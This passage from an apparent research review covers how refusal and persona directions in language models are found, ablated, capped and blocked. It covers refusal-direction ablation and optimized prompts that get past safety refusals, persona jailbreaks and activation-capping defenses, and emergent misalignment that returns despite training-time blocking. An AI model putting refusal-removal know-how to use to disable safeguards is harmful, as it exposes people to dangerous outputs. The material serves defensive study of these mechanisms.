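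cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ ablated, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. The ablation runs through all the layers, so the criterion also captures indirect effects that build up with depth. In practice the search only penalizes differences between the two sides, measured at the last token of harmful requests, so the independence is approximate.

Several directions passed this test and still controlled refusal better than random vectors, though each new one was generally weaker than those before it. Ablating more of them together in Gemma 2 2B made the model comply with more harmful requests, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the mean-difference direction alone. Ablating several mean-difference directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain, presumably because they are repeated estimates of much the same direction.

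This is good evidence that refusal in that model has more than one source. A direction found by optimization might still be one that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for and found prompts that lower the activation's alignment with one of the independent directions. These prompts got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. But they optimized every direction toward the same example answers, which they had produced with the mean-difference direction, so the search for directions may have missed less closely related mechanisms.

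### Steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions an experimenter needs for reliable control. They measured control as the share of answers that changed as intended and remained coherent. They define a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions t for which control does not get worse as the number of directions increases to t, and levels off beyond t. Both conditions must hold for adding the directions to the activations and for ablating them.

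They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and adding more helped little. This is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, because a cone contains many directions that each work, while steering dimensionality is the number needed at once. The result is harder to reconcile with the additive gains in Gemma 2 2B, but the models differ, and once one direction suppresses nearly all refusals in a test, others have little left to improve.

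Wang, Miehling and colleagues got a different result for what they call refusal in general contexts. They produced these refusals by telling the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Ablating the safety direction did little to stop these refusals, and five directions derived from them did not reliably control them either. Ablating these directions was ineffective in Llama in every setting, and ablating three or more made Qwen's text less coherent.

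Instructed refusal may therefore need more than five dimensions, but the five directions may also have been the wrong ones. One setting used plain harmful requests with no instruction to refuse. A single safety direction suppresses refusal of such requests in Llama, but the five general directions failed there too, so they did not adequately capture a direction known to work. They were extracted from the last token of a question followed by a completed refusal or answer, and a model's activation after refusing may differ from its activation just before refusing.

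The ablation also covered only the middle third of the layers. This was enough to suppress safety refusals, but when the prompt explicitly told the model to refuse, the last third could still retrieve that instruction from earlier tokens and influence the output. The experiment therefore shows that a direction for one kind of refusal need not control another, but it does not establish how many directions are involved in instructed refusal.

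### Overlap with what all prompts share

Two groups of prompts can differ along a direction even if much of that direction has little to do with the concept it is meant to represent. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) studied this in eight models by ablating a refusal direction after the last block. Only the final normalization and final matrix follow that block, so no later layer could compensate within the forward pass.

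After the estimated refusal direction was ablated in Llama-3.2-3B, 86% of answers to harmful requests still opened with a refusal. Last-layer activations share a large component across prompts, and the estimated direction had a cosine of 0.44 with that component. As a result, activations for harmful requests had an average cosine of 0.32 with the direction, and those for harmless requests had −0.28. Ablation therefore changed both by similar amounts, in opposite directions. With an estimate that excluded the shared component, the averages were 0.58 and 0. Ablating this direction left only 19% of answers to harmful requests opening with a refusal, so the original failure was mostly due to the estimate.

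The overlap also means that a projection of zero does not necessarily mean the concept is absent. Suppose harmless requests have an average projection of 5 and harmful ones 9. Ablation moves both to 0, far below the normal value for a harmless request. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this point and reports that one model produced nonsense after ablation.

In the experiments by Dang and Ngo, Gemma-2-9B collapsed into repeated words on half of the prompts. Of two automatic judges meant to detect harmful answers, one labeled 1.7% of these broken outputs harmful and the other labeled 98.3%. A study that does not check for coherence could therefore report the same intervention as an almost complete failure or an almost complete success.

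The better estimate prevented the collapse, and Gemma's answers no longer opened with a refusal, but in 116 of 240 cases the model deflected the request later in the answer. The intervention had changed only the choice of each next token. The layers below it ran unedited and could still represent the request as harmful, so the deflections may not be recovery over generated text, although they look like it. Dang and Ngo fitted a second direction to the deflections. It had a cosine of at most 0.20 with the first, and ablating it alone had no effect, so they could not find a single direction that carries this second stage of refusal.

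Ablation worked even less well on emotional tone, which is spread over a whole text. At three times the normal strength, it removed 60% of an emotion's characteristic words but lowered the judged level of emotion by only 19 points.

### Sharp components

A small part of a steering vector can also work against the rest. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which a tiny change to the vector has a large and erratic effect on the output. Their loss was −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of a first token that signals the desired behavior. They computed its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The 15 directions with the strongest curvature, called the sharp directions, contained only 1% to 5% of the squared length of ordinary mean-difference vectors.

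The effect of this small part was clearest when the researchers tried to strengthen refusal. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. Adding the refusal vector lowered this to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. After they removed the sharp components, the same vector raised refusals to between 88% and 98%. Llama-3.1-8B refused 62% without steering, between 24% and 52% with the full vector, and about 75% with the vector without its sharp components.

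Azizi and colleagues also report that steering along the sharp components alone reversed the intended behavior in all 36 conditions they tested, on 53% to 100% of inputs. This is weaker evidence because the measure, as they define it, counts every input on which the steered model prefers the opposite token, including those where it already did so without steering. Random vectors scored 60% to 86% on this measure in most conditions.

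Their refusal vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.20 with the direction produced by Arditi and colleagues' method. The two groups used different examples, and Arditi and colleagues had selected their vector for its effect on refusal. Two reasonable procedures can therefore produce nearly perpendicular "refusal directions", where adding one strengthens refusal and adding the other weakens it.

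### Weak separation and too few examples

Some estimates are poor because the two groups of training examples overlap too much. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured their separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of group 1 + total variance of group 2)

Here μ is the difference between the group averages, and the total variance is the sum of the variances across all dimensions. If the averages are 4 units apart and each group has a total variance of 16, the ratio is 16/32 = 0.5.

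Across six models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's choice between two answers. To investigate why, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the estimated direction matched the true one, and almost no relation to how much the concept directions overlapped. The evidence from real models is only correlational, and the tests used multiple-choice questions instead of free text.

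The number of examples matters as well. With n independent examples in each group, the average squared error of the mean difference is the sum of the two total variances divided by n. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of this error is perpendicular to the true difference, so

cos²(estimate, truth) ≈ n·SNR / (1 + n·SNR)

where SNR now stands for the ratio computed from the true difference. With a ratio of 0.1, 20 examples per group give a cosine of about 0.82 and 128 give about 0.96. Azizi and colleagues used 20 pairs, and Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind. More examples reduce this random error, but they don't correct a consistent difference between the groups that is unrelated to the concept, such as prompt length.

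### Distinguishing these failures from self-repair

When a behavior survives an ablation, an experimenter cannot identify the cause from the model's output alone, but can learn more by measuring the projection on v at later layers, with and without the edit. Suppose the projection is 4 at layer 20, a later layer always adds 2, and a counterweight subtracts 1.5, so the final projection is 4.5. The experimenter then ablates v at layer 20. If the later layers write exactly what they wrote before, the final projection is 0 + 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which means that the edit covered too few layers. If the counterweight stops subtracting because its input is gone, the final projection is 2, and only the extra 1.5 is self-repair.

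The experimenter can't make this comparison after ablating v at every layer, because the projection on v is then always zero. Any compensation has to appear along another direction w. The table shows what each explanation predicts when w also carries the behavior, or when w is a better estimate than v of the direction that carries it.

| Why the behavior survives | What later layers write along v after a one-layer edit | Projection on w after removing v | Effect of also removing w |
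|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers write v anyway | Same as before | About the same | Small if v is blocked at every layer |
| The behavior also uses w | Same as before | Same or lower | Behavior falls further |
| v is a poor estimate of w | Little change | Mostly intact | About the same as removing w alone |
| Self-repair | More than before, or less opposition | Higher, if the repair uses w | Behavior falls further |

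Removing a second direction, w, along with the first, v, is not enough to identify self-repair. If both directions carry active signals that can each trigger a refusal, removing either one changes little, while removing both has a large effect. The same pattern appears if w is a dormant backup that switches on when v is removed. When only v is removed, the projection on w stays about the same if both signals were already active, but rises if w is a backup.

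By this test, the perpendicular directions in Gemma 2 2B show dependence rather than repair, since ablating one weakened the other. The results for the representationally independent directions are consistent with incomplete coverage, because ablating one left the others about as strong as before and ablating several had a larger combined effect. Neither result rules out compensation along an unmeasured direction. A more general check is to hold all later layers at their original outputs, as in the experiments on attention heads. If the behavior then disappears, the later layers' response to the edit was sustaining it.

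When an ablation removes only some of the directions that carry a concept, the model may also be able to rebuild what was removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines models that run the same layers several times for each token. In one of them, Ouro, ablating a single concept direction during the second loop left all 42 tested answers unchanged, while ablating ten directions in that loop left only 6 unchanged. The paper's explanation is that later loops can rebuild one missing direction from what remains, but not ten. Ablating more directions can also do more general damage, so the drop doesn't prove this. A direct test would measure whether the projection on the removed direction returns in the third loop, and whether that loop writes more along that direction than usual.

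## Clamping a persona direction at a few layers

Lu and colleagues propose activation capping as a defense against harmful personas. It keeps a model's projection on the Assistant Axis from falling below a set minimum. They apply it at 8 of 64 layers in one model and 16 of 80 in another. The defense could fail if the other layers undo the change, or if the axis misses part of what makes a model adopt a harmful persona.

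### From 275 characters to one axis

Lu and colleagues built the axis for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compiled 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and leviathan, and five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. They chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A separate language model judged whether each answer fully adopted the role, partly adopted it or ignored it.

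For each role with at least ten fully role-played answers, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of those answers. They did the same for the model's default persona, using answers it gave with no system prompt or with neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself". At each layer, they then computed

Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the role vectors

The axis therefore has a separate direction at each layer, and a high projection means that the model is close to its default persona.

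To check that the axis affects behavior, the researchers added it to the activations at a single middle layer. They tested this on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without steering, the jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a persona. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers, mostly because the models redirected the request to something harmless. But Anthropic warns in its summary of the work that constant steering could hurt the model's capabilities, which is why the researchers developed capping.

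### Setting the floor and the layers

Lu and colleagues set the floor at a percentile of the projections of the answers they had collected for the axis. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers against preserving capabilities. It was also close to the average projection of the default Assistant's answers. They probably counted percentiles from the Assistant end of the axis, since most of the collected answers were role-play and the Assistant lies near that end. If so, about three quarters of the collected answers fell below the floor. Many ordinary Assistant answers would also fall below a floor near the Assistant's average, so capping probably shifts those slightly too.

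The layers were chosen by capping ranges of adjacent layers at various depths, with 4, 8 or 16 layers per range in Qwen and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The cap applied at every token.

With these settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% (roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary). Scores stayed about the same on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings using these same evaluations, so the reduction might be smaller on new jailbreaks.

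If the jailbreaks succeed 65% to 89% of the time without capping, a 60% reduction would still leave them succeeding 26% to 35% of the time, far more often than the same requests succeed without a persona. Some of the remaining harm may come from parts of a persona that the axis does not capture. In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. With capping, Qwen still took on the role, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused.

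In the same conversation without capping, the projection on the axis dropped when Qwen began to comply, but with capping it did not. Lu and colleagues measured this projection at layer 32, the middle layer, while the first capped layer was 46. Within a forward pass, the cap cannot change activations at layer 32, because they depend only on earlier layers. The cap must have changed the words Qwen wrote, and processing those words then produced more Assistant-like activations. Generated text therefore reinforced the defense here, whereas in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments it helped models escape steering. But Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages from the original conversation, so the simulated user could not respond to the changed answers by pushing harder.

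### Why one layer was not enough

Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. Given the formula for capping, this means that on at least some tokens, the projection falls below a later layer's floor after the first cap. If a cap at layer 46 had kept the projection above the floors at layers 47 to 53, the caps at those layers would have changed nothing, and capping all eight layers would have been no better than capping the first. Self-repair, in which later layers push the projection back down after a cap, could explain this result, but there are other possible explanations.

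Suppose a cap raises a projection from 1 to 4, and each of the next ten layers subtracts 0.3, which brings the projection back to 1. If the experimenter also caps those ten layers, each cap adds back the 0.3 and the projection stays at 4.

Whether this counts as self-repair depends on what the ten layers write when there is no cap.

| What the ten later layers do | Projection without the cap | Projection with the cap | Difference at the end |
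|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.3 each only after the cap | 1 → 1 | 4 → 1 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.3 each in both runs | 1 → −2 | 4 → 1 | 3 |

In the first case, the later layers have canceled the cap's whole effect. In the second, they have canceled none of it, because they are building the persona as they would have anyway. As with ablation, only a comparison with the unedited run can distinguish the two cases.

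The example also shows that capping can work without raising the final projection. In Qwen, about ten uncapped layers follow the last capped layer. If each of them subtracted 0.3, the projection would be back at 1 by the output, even after eight capped layers. Any benefit would then have to come from what the layers computed while the projection was high.

Later layers could keep building the persona because the cap leaves most of the relevant information in place. It changes every token whose projection is too low, but only along one direction, so a later attention head can still copy the instruction to play a character from the jailbreak's tokens to the current token. Uncapped information at other tokens may matter here, as it probably did when Shih and colleagues patched one layer at a single token.

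The floor may also rise with depth. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of traits that pass from one language model to the next through training, measured projections on a trait direction in a 28-layer model. The average projection rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, mostly because the residual stream vector gets longer. As a fraction of that vector's length, the projection was 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. If projections on the Assistant Axis grow similarly, floors calibrated separately for each layer grow too. For example, an activation raised to 4 at one layer would fall short of a floor of 5 a few layers later, even if no layer had subtracted anything.

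*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) avoids this problem by capping with a floor on the cosine similarity between the activation and a direction, which does not depend on the activation's length. The paper uses this to keep steered activations close to a direction for coherent English, so it is an independent use of capping but does not test it against jailbreaks.

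The axis can also change direction between layers. If the axes at layers 46 and 50 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a shift of 3 along the first is a shift of only 2.4 along the second. A cap at layer 50 might then add a further shift, even though nothing has undone the cap at layer 46.

Finally, a single cap may be too weak, because it raises the projection only to the floor. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by steering at one middle layer, so later layers evidently don't cancel every one-layer push along the axis. But that steering used a different kind of push, at an earlier layer than the best caps, so later layers could still cancel a one-layer cap.

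The effect of steering can depend heavily on the layer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also describes steering one layer at a time with the same strength. Steering at layers 8, 14 and 16 produced the trait in 1, 4 and 6 of 300 samples respectively, but steering at layer 24 produced it in 225. Someone who tested only the earlier layers might have concluded that steering a single layer never works.

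### What erasing a concept at one layer guarantees

Research on concept erasure gives a precise account of what an edit at one layer can and cannot prevent. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at telling groups of activations apart exactly when all the groups have the same average. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two groups, it replaces an activation x with

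x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the average over both groups, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Substituting either group's average for x gives μ, so the two averages become equal. Directional ablation along δ also makes them equal, but it usually changes the activations more.

A cap does not give this guarantee, even at the layer where it acts. Suppose role-played answers have projections between 0 and 2, and Assistant answers have projections between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. A floor of 4 moves all the role-played answers to exactly 4, but the Assistant average is still 5, so a linear readout at a later layer can still separate the two groups. Individual characters may also differ along directions that the cap does not change.

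Even perfect linear erasure does not stop a nonlinear layer from recovering the concept. Suppose that, after erasure, role-played answers have a value of 2 or −2 equally often along some direction, while Assistant answers have a value of 0. Both groups average 0, so no linear classifier can separate them on this value. An MLP can do so with two neurons, which compute

max(x − 1, 0) + max(−x − 1, 0)

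This sum is 1 for every role-played answer and 0 for every Assistant answer. Once the MLP writes it to the residual stream, the group averages differ and a linear classifier can separate the groups again. The MLP computes the same function with or without the erasure, so this kind of recovery need not be a reaction to the edit.

Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit and apply an edit at the first layer, then fit each later edit on activations that already reflect the earlier ones. Edits fitted on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the activations in later layers. The same concern applies to capping, since Lu and colleagues calibrated their axes and floors on uncapped answers. Each cap still enforces its floor, but once earlier layers are capped, the axis may no longer be the best direction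 for separating the Assistant from other personas.

To test scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In LLaMA 7B, the loss on ordinary text, measured in bits per byte, rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Erasing the same number of random dimensions left the loss at 0.69, so the damage was specific to the concept. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it also removed useful information unrelated to parts of speech.

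They also erased part-of-speech information from BERT, an older 12-layer model, one layer at a time. This changed predictions only slightly at the earlier layers and most at layer 11. Later layers may have recovered the information after an early erasure, but they did not test this. The information might also have reached the later layers in a nonlinear form that the erasure left intact.

### An experiment that would settle it

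To find out why a one-layer cap falls short, an experimenter could run a model on jailbreak prompts followed by fixed answers, with and without a cap at one layer. The text is the same in both runs, so any difference in later activations comes from the cap. The experimenter would then measure how much the cap changed the projection on each later layer's axis, both in absolute terms and relative to the norm of the residual stream.

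Some of this change is passive, because the original shift stays in the residual stream and overlaps with the later axis. In the example with a cosine similarity of 0.8, a shift of 3 produces a passive change of 2.4. Later layers have opposed the shift if the measured change is smaller than 2.4, and amplified it if the change is larger.

The experimenter could then repeat the capped run but hold each later layer's contribution along the axis at its value from the uncapped run. This stops the later layers from responding to the cap along the axis but lets the rest of their output change. Comparing the probabilities of a harmful answer and a refusal between the two capped runs would show whether that response had been weakening the defense.

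| Why one layer falls short | Change along later axes | Effect of blocking the response |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers cancel the shift | Smaller than the passive part | Change is restored and harmful answers become less likely |
| Later layers keep building the persona | About equal to the passive part | Little |
| The floor rises with depth | About equal to the passive part, but shrinking relative to the stream | Little |
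| The axis changes direction | About equal to the passive part, which is small | Little |

Random shifts of the same size would show whether later layers counteract the persona direction specifically or any unusual change. The experimenter would also need to let the model write its own answers, since a small change in the probabilities of a fixed answer might not prevent a harmful answer. Testing caps at several layers would guard against choosing one where steering happens not to work.

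Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, did much of the measurement part for a different intervention. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, they computed their own axis from the default Assistant to four role-played characters. They then steered single SAE latents at one layer and measured the projection on the axis at every later layer. They estimated the passive part using random latents and subtracted it.

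Some of the latents that Danilov and colleagues tested make writing more vivid when added and bring back the Assistant's voice when subtracted. Adding these latents moved activations in later layers toward the role-played characters, and subtracting them moved the activations toward the Assistant. For latents steered at layer 9, the gap between adding and subtracting peaked around layer 20, so later layers were amplifying the change over much of the network. However, the team had selected latents that visibly affected the model's writing, which would exclude any whose effect later layers cancel. They also steered along the latents' own directions rather than along the axis.

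Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, came closer to comparing one layer with several. They had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate how happy or sad each one was. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations and used the probes' weights as steering directions. Steering at one early layer did not change the ratings, and probes at later layers showed the effect fading within a few layers. When they steered at layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output.

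Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair. Their measurements fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the probes read different directions at different layers. Each layer's probe has its own weights, so a later probe could miss a shift that is still in the residual stream. Subtracting the passive part would help separate the two explanations.

Steering with a difference of means instead of probe weights required only a single layer. This result is more relevant to capping because the Assistant Axis is also a difference of means. It suggests that later layers do not routinely cancel the effect of steering along such a direction at one layer, at least for emotions in a smaller model.

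*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) also compared difference-of-means steering at one layer and at several, with the aim of reducing toxicity, anger and sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods had a measurable effect while keeping the text fluent in five combinations of model and dataset, and steering several layers worked better in four of them. Saadatinia and colleagues argue that aligned pushes at successive layers stop later layers from compensating for earlier pushes. But several small pushes may also add up to a larger total push before the text degrades, which could explain the advantage without any compensation.

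### Steering a few attention heads instead

The number of layers a defense needs may depend on where the persona enters the residual stream. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, traced this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. For each persona, they computed a difference of means before and after every attention layer and MLP. The persona's direction in the residual stream changed sharply at one attention layer, usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed stable through the remaining layers.

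They scored each head in that layer by the dot product between its contribution to the persona and the whole attention layer's contribution. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six personas. When a system prompt assigned Qwen a persona, switching off high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 sharply reduced how strongly the persona appeared, but switching off random heads did not. So the rest of the network did not fully compensate for the loss of these heads, although it may have done so partly.

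Izawa and colleagues then compared steering only the three heads with steering the residual stream after the MLP, which is also where capping acts. They measured how strongly each method could express or suppress a persona while keeping the text coherent. When the goal was to make Qwen humorous, steering the heads scored an average of 60.7 out of 100, and steering the residual stream scored 17.8. Across both models, steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons with the other steering sites. The exceptions in Llama involved strengthening harmful traits, which a defense would not do.

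Head steering could be combined with capping by setting a floor on what the heads write. But Izawa and colleagues tested personas set with system prompts, not the jailbreaks or long conversations that Lu and colleagues used. Earlier layers may also have already written persona information to the stream, and steering the heads would leave it there.

Izawa and colleagues found persona heads in several layers of two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the larger models that Lu and colleagues capped also have persona heads in several layers, the later heads would still write their usual output after a cap at one layer. The projection could then fall below the next floor without any self-repair, and a defense might need to cap only the layers where those heads write.

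## Fine-tuning against a blocked or steered direction

In the interventions described so far, an experimenter edited the model's activations while its weights stayed fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the model's training on new data. If a direction is blocked during fine-tuning, the model may learn to produce the same behavior through other features, a process called learned rerouting. Unlike self-repair, learned rerouting takes many training steps. It also occurs only if the blocked behavior would help lower the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

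Suppose that a model fits its training data best when it writes a total signal of 4, split between an amount a along direction v and an amount b along direction w. A penalty of strength λ discourages writing along v, so training minimizes

(4 − a − b)² + λa²

If b changes much more slowly than a, b is still near 0 early in training, and the best value of a is 4/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 this is 1, so the block seems to have removed three quarters of the signal. But the remaining error keeps increasing b, and training ends with a = 0 and b = 4. The signal is then back at full strength and the penalty is zero.

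### Blocking emergent misalignment

The best-documented case of learned rerouting comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues that models that learned to write insecure code also became more likely to promote anti-human views. Many other narrow datasets have since had the same effect.

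Ustaomeroglu and Qu designed BLOCK-EM to prevent this. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. After one epoch (one pass through the data), 40% of the model's answers to a separate set of general prompts were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. They then searched for the latents responsible among the roughly 131,000 in an SAE at layer 20 of the model's 32.

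The researchers searched in three stages. First, they compared each latent's average activation in the original and misaligned models on another 44 prompts, and kept the 250 latents whose activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most. Some of these latents might have changed without causing misalignment, so the researchers next steered the original model along each latent's direction to see whether misalignment appeared, and steered the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it went away. Finally, they adjusted the steering strength separately for each of the best candidates, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and selected 20 latents.

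They then fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty added to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = training loss + λ × blocking loss

blocking loss = average over answer tokens of [ Σ over K⁺ of max(zₖ − zₖ⁰, 0)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(zₖ⁰ − zₖ, 0)² ]

Here zₖ is the activation of latent k in the model being trained, and zₖ⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model given the same text. K⁺ contains the selected latents whose activations had risen in the misaligned model, and K⁻ contains those whose activations had fallen. If a latent in K⁺ has an activation of 2 in the original model, a rise to 2.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, while a fall to 1.5 adds nothing. The penalty therefore applies only to movement toward misalignment.

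With λ = 1,000, misalignment after financial fine-tuning fell from 40% to 21%. With λ = 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Using the same 20 latents with λ = 13,000 reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains of bad training data, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned the narrow bad behavior in their training data, with performance on it about 4% lower.

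Blocking 20 random latents had no effect, and blocking the 20 whose activations changed most, chosen without the steering tests, had only a partial effect. Randomly reassigning latents between K⁺ and K⁻ also weakened the result. Misalignment fell sharply only once the penalty covered about 13 latents, so blocking a single direction would have been far from enough, even within one layer.

### Why the misalignment came back

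When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. At λ = 3,000, it reached about 32% after two epochs. The blocking loss stayed near zero throughout, as in the two-direction example, so the model was not simply incurring a large penalty. However, this loss covers only the answers in the training data, so it does not show that the blocked latents also stayed inactive on the prompts used to test for misalignment.

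The researchers considered three explanations. One was that the latents' meanings had drifted as the weights changed, so the penalty no longer targeted the right features. The SAE still reconstructed layer-20 activations accurately after extended training. This is weak evidence against drift, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well even if later layers now use some of its latents differently. The researchers also relied partly on earlier research in which SAE features stayed fairly stable through fine-tuning.

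Another possibility was that later layers bypassed the penalty by learning to produce misaligned answers from layer-20 activations that incurred little penalty. The penalty at layer 20 affects only the weights up to that layer, while layers 21 to 32 train on the ordinary loss alone. To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 at their original weights and trained only the layers before them. Misalignment still returned, so the later layers did not need to learn anything new. With those layers frozen, fine-tuning can affect the output only by changing the activations that leave layer 20.

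The later layers might still have been able to produce misalignment by themselves when they were free to learn. The researchers checked this in a model that had become misaligned again. At every generated token, they replaced the layer-20 activation with the original model's activation for the same text. Misaligned answers disappeared, no answers became incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The fine-tuned later layers were still in place, so they were not enough to produce the misalignment without the changed activations from layer 20. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced activations only at the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time. Replacing them before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or later.

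Replacing a whole activation shows how deep in the network the change lies, but not which features it involves. To test the third explanation, that the model had switched to other features at layer 20, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the newly misaligned model. They scored each latent by how much misalignment steering with it could cause in the original model, plus how much steering in the opposite direction could remove from the misaligned one. The 20 new latents averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set, so layer 20 still had other directions that could control the behavior.

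Blocking 100 latents drawn from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout extended training. This fits the third explanation, but the researchers had also found that larger sets generally block more misalignment. Without a comparison to 100 latents from the first search alone, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new latents.

The evidence suggests that the model rerouted through other features at or before the blocked layer, rather than later layers repairing the damage. It could do so because the penalty left some usable directions free, and the model came to rely on them during further training. Blocking more directions at layer 20 may therefore help more than adding blocks at later layers. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu moved the whole method to the last layer, it worked much less well, although their SAE for that layer came from a slightly different version of the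 model.

A model's weights don't change without further training, so the result does not mean that a model will learn to circumvent a cap that a developer adds after training. The risk arises if someone fine-tunes the model while the cap is running, or trains it on any signal that rewards behavior the cap suppresses.

### Supplying the trait during training

A penalty raises the loss for one way of fitting the training data. Preventative steering, proposed in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), instead changes what the model learns from the data. The experimenter adds a multiple of an unwanted trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stops when training ends.

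Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can keep it from learning that trait. Suppose a model's projection on an "evil" direction is 1, and the model fits some malicious training text best when the projection is 5. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the projection toward 5. If the experimenter instead adds a steering vector that raises the projection by 6 throughout training, the projection starts at 7, so training lowers the model's own contribution by 2, to −1. Once the experimenter removes the vector, the model is further from the trait than when it started.

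In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers, which raised its average projection on an evil persona direction by 5.7. When they used preventative steering during the same fine-tuning, the average projection ended 7.0 below its starting value, measured with the steering vector removed.

The researchers also examined the gradient, which gives the direction in which training would push each activation to reduce the loss. At the start of ordinary fine-tuning, this push had an average cosine similarity of 0.012 with the evil direction. With the steering vector present, the similarity was −0.021, so the push along the evil direction had changed sign. Both values are small, but controlling the sign directly had a large effect. When the researchers forced the push along the evil direction to be negative at every layer, without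 steering, the model scored 0.5 out of 100 for the trait after one epoch on malicious data, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. Forcing the push to be positive produced a score of 97.7 even on harmless data, though this also made the text much less coherent.

Entirely removing the gradient's component along the evil direction hardly helped, leaving the score at 89.6. The model therefore acquired the trait without any direct training signal along that direction. It may have used other directions, as in BLOCK-EM, but this result does not prove it, because the rest of the gradient could still have changed the weights in a way that moved the activations along the evil direction.

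This result also bears on concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), which ablates the directions of unwanted concepts during training and stops ablating them afterward. Moving an activation along an ablated direction doesn't affect later computation, so the gradient at that point has no component along the direction. Grant and colleagues removed the same gradient component but left the concept in the activations. Concept ablation also prevents later layers from using the concept during training, which should make it a stronger defense. Like BLOCK-EM, though, it doesn't change which behavior training on the data reinforces, so during long training the model could in principle come to rely on directions that the experimenter did not ablate.

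### Asking for the trait in the prompt

In inoculation prompting, the experimenter adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues found that one system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings while preserving the narrow behavior the models were trained on. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time, in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They argue that it is easier to use than preventative steering because it changes only the prompts.

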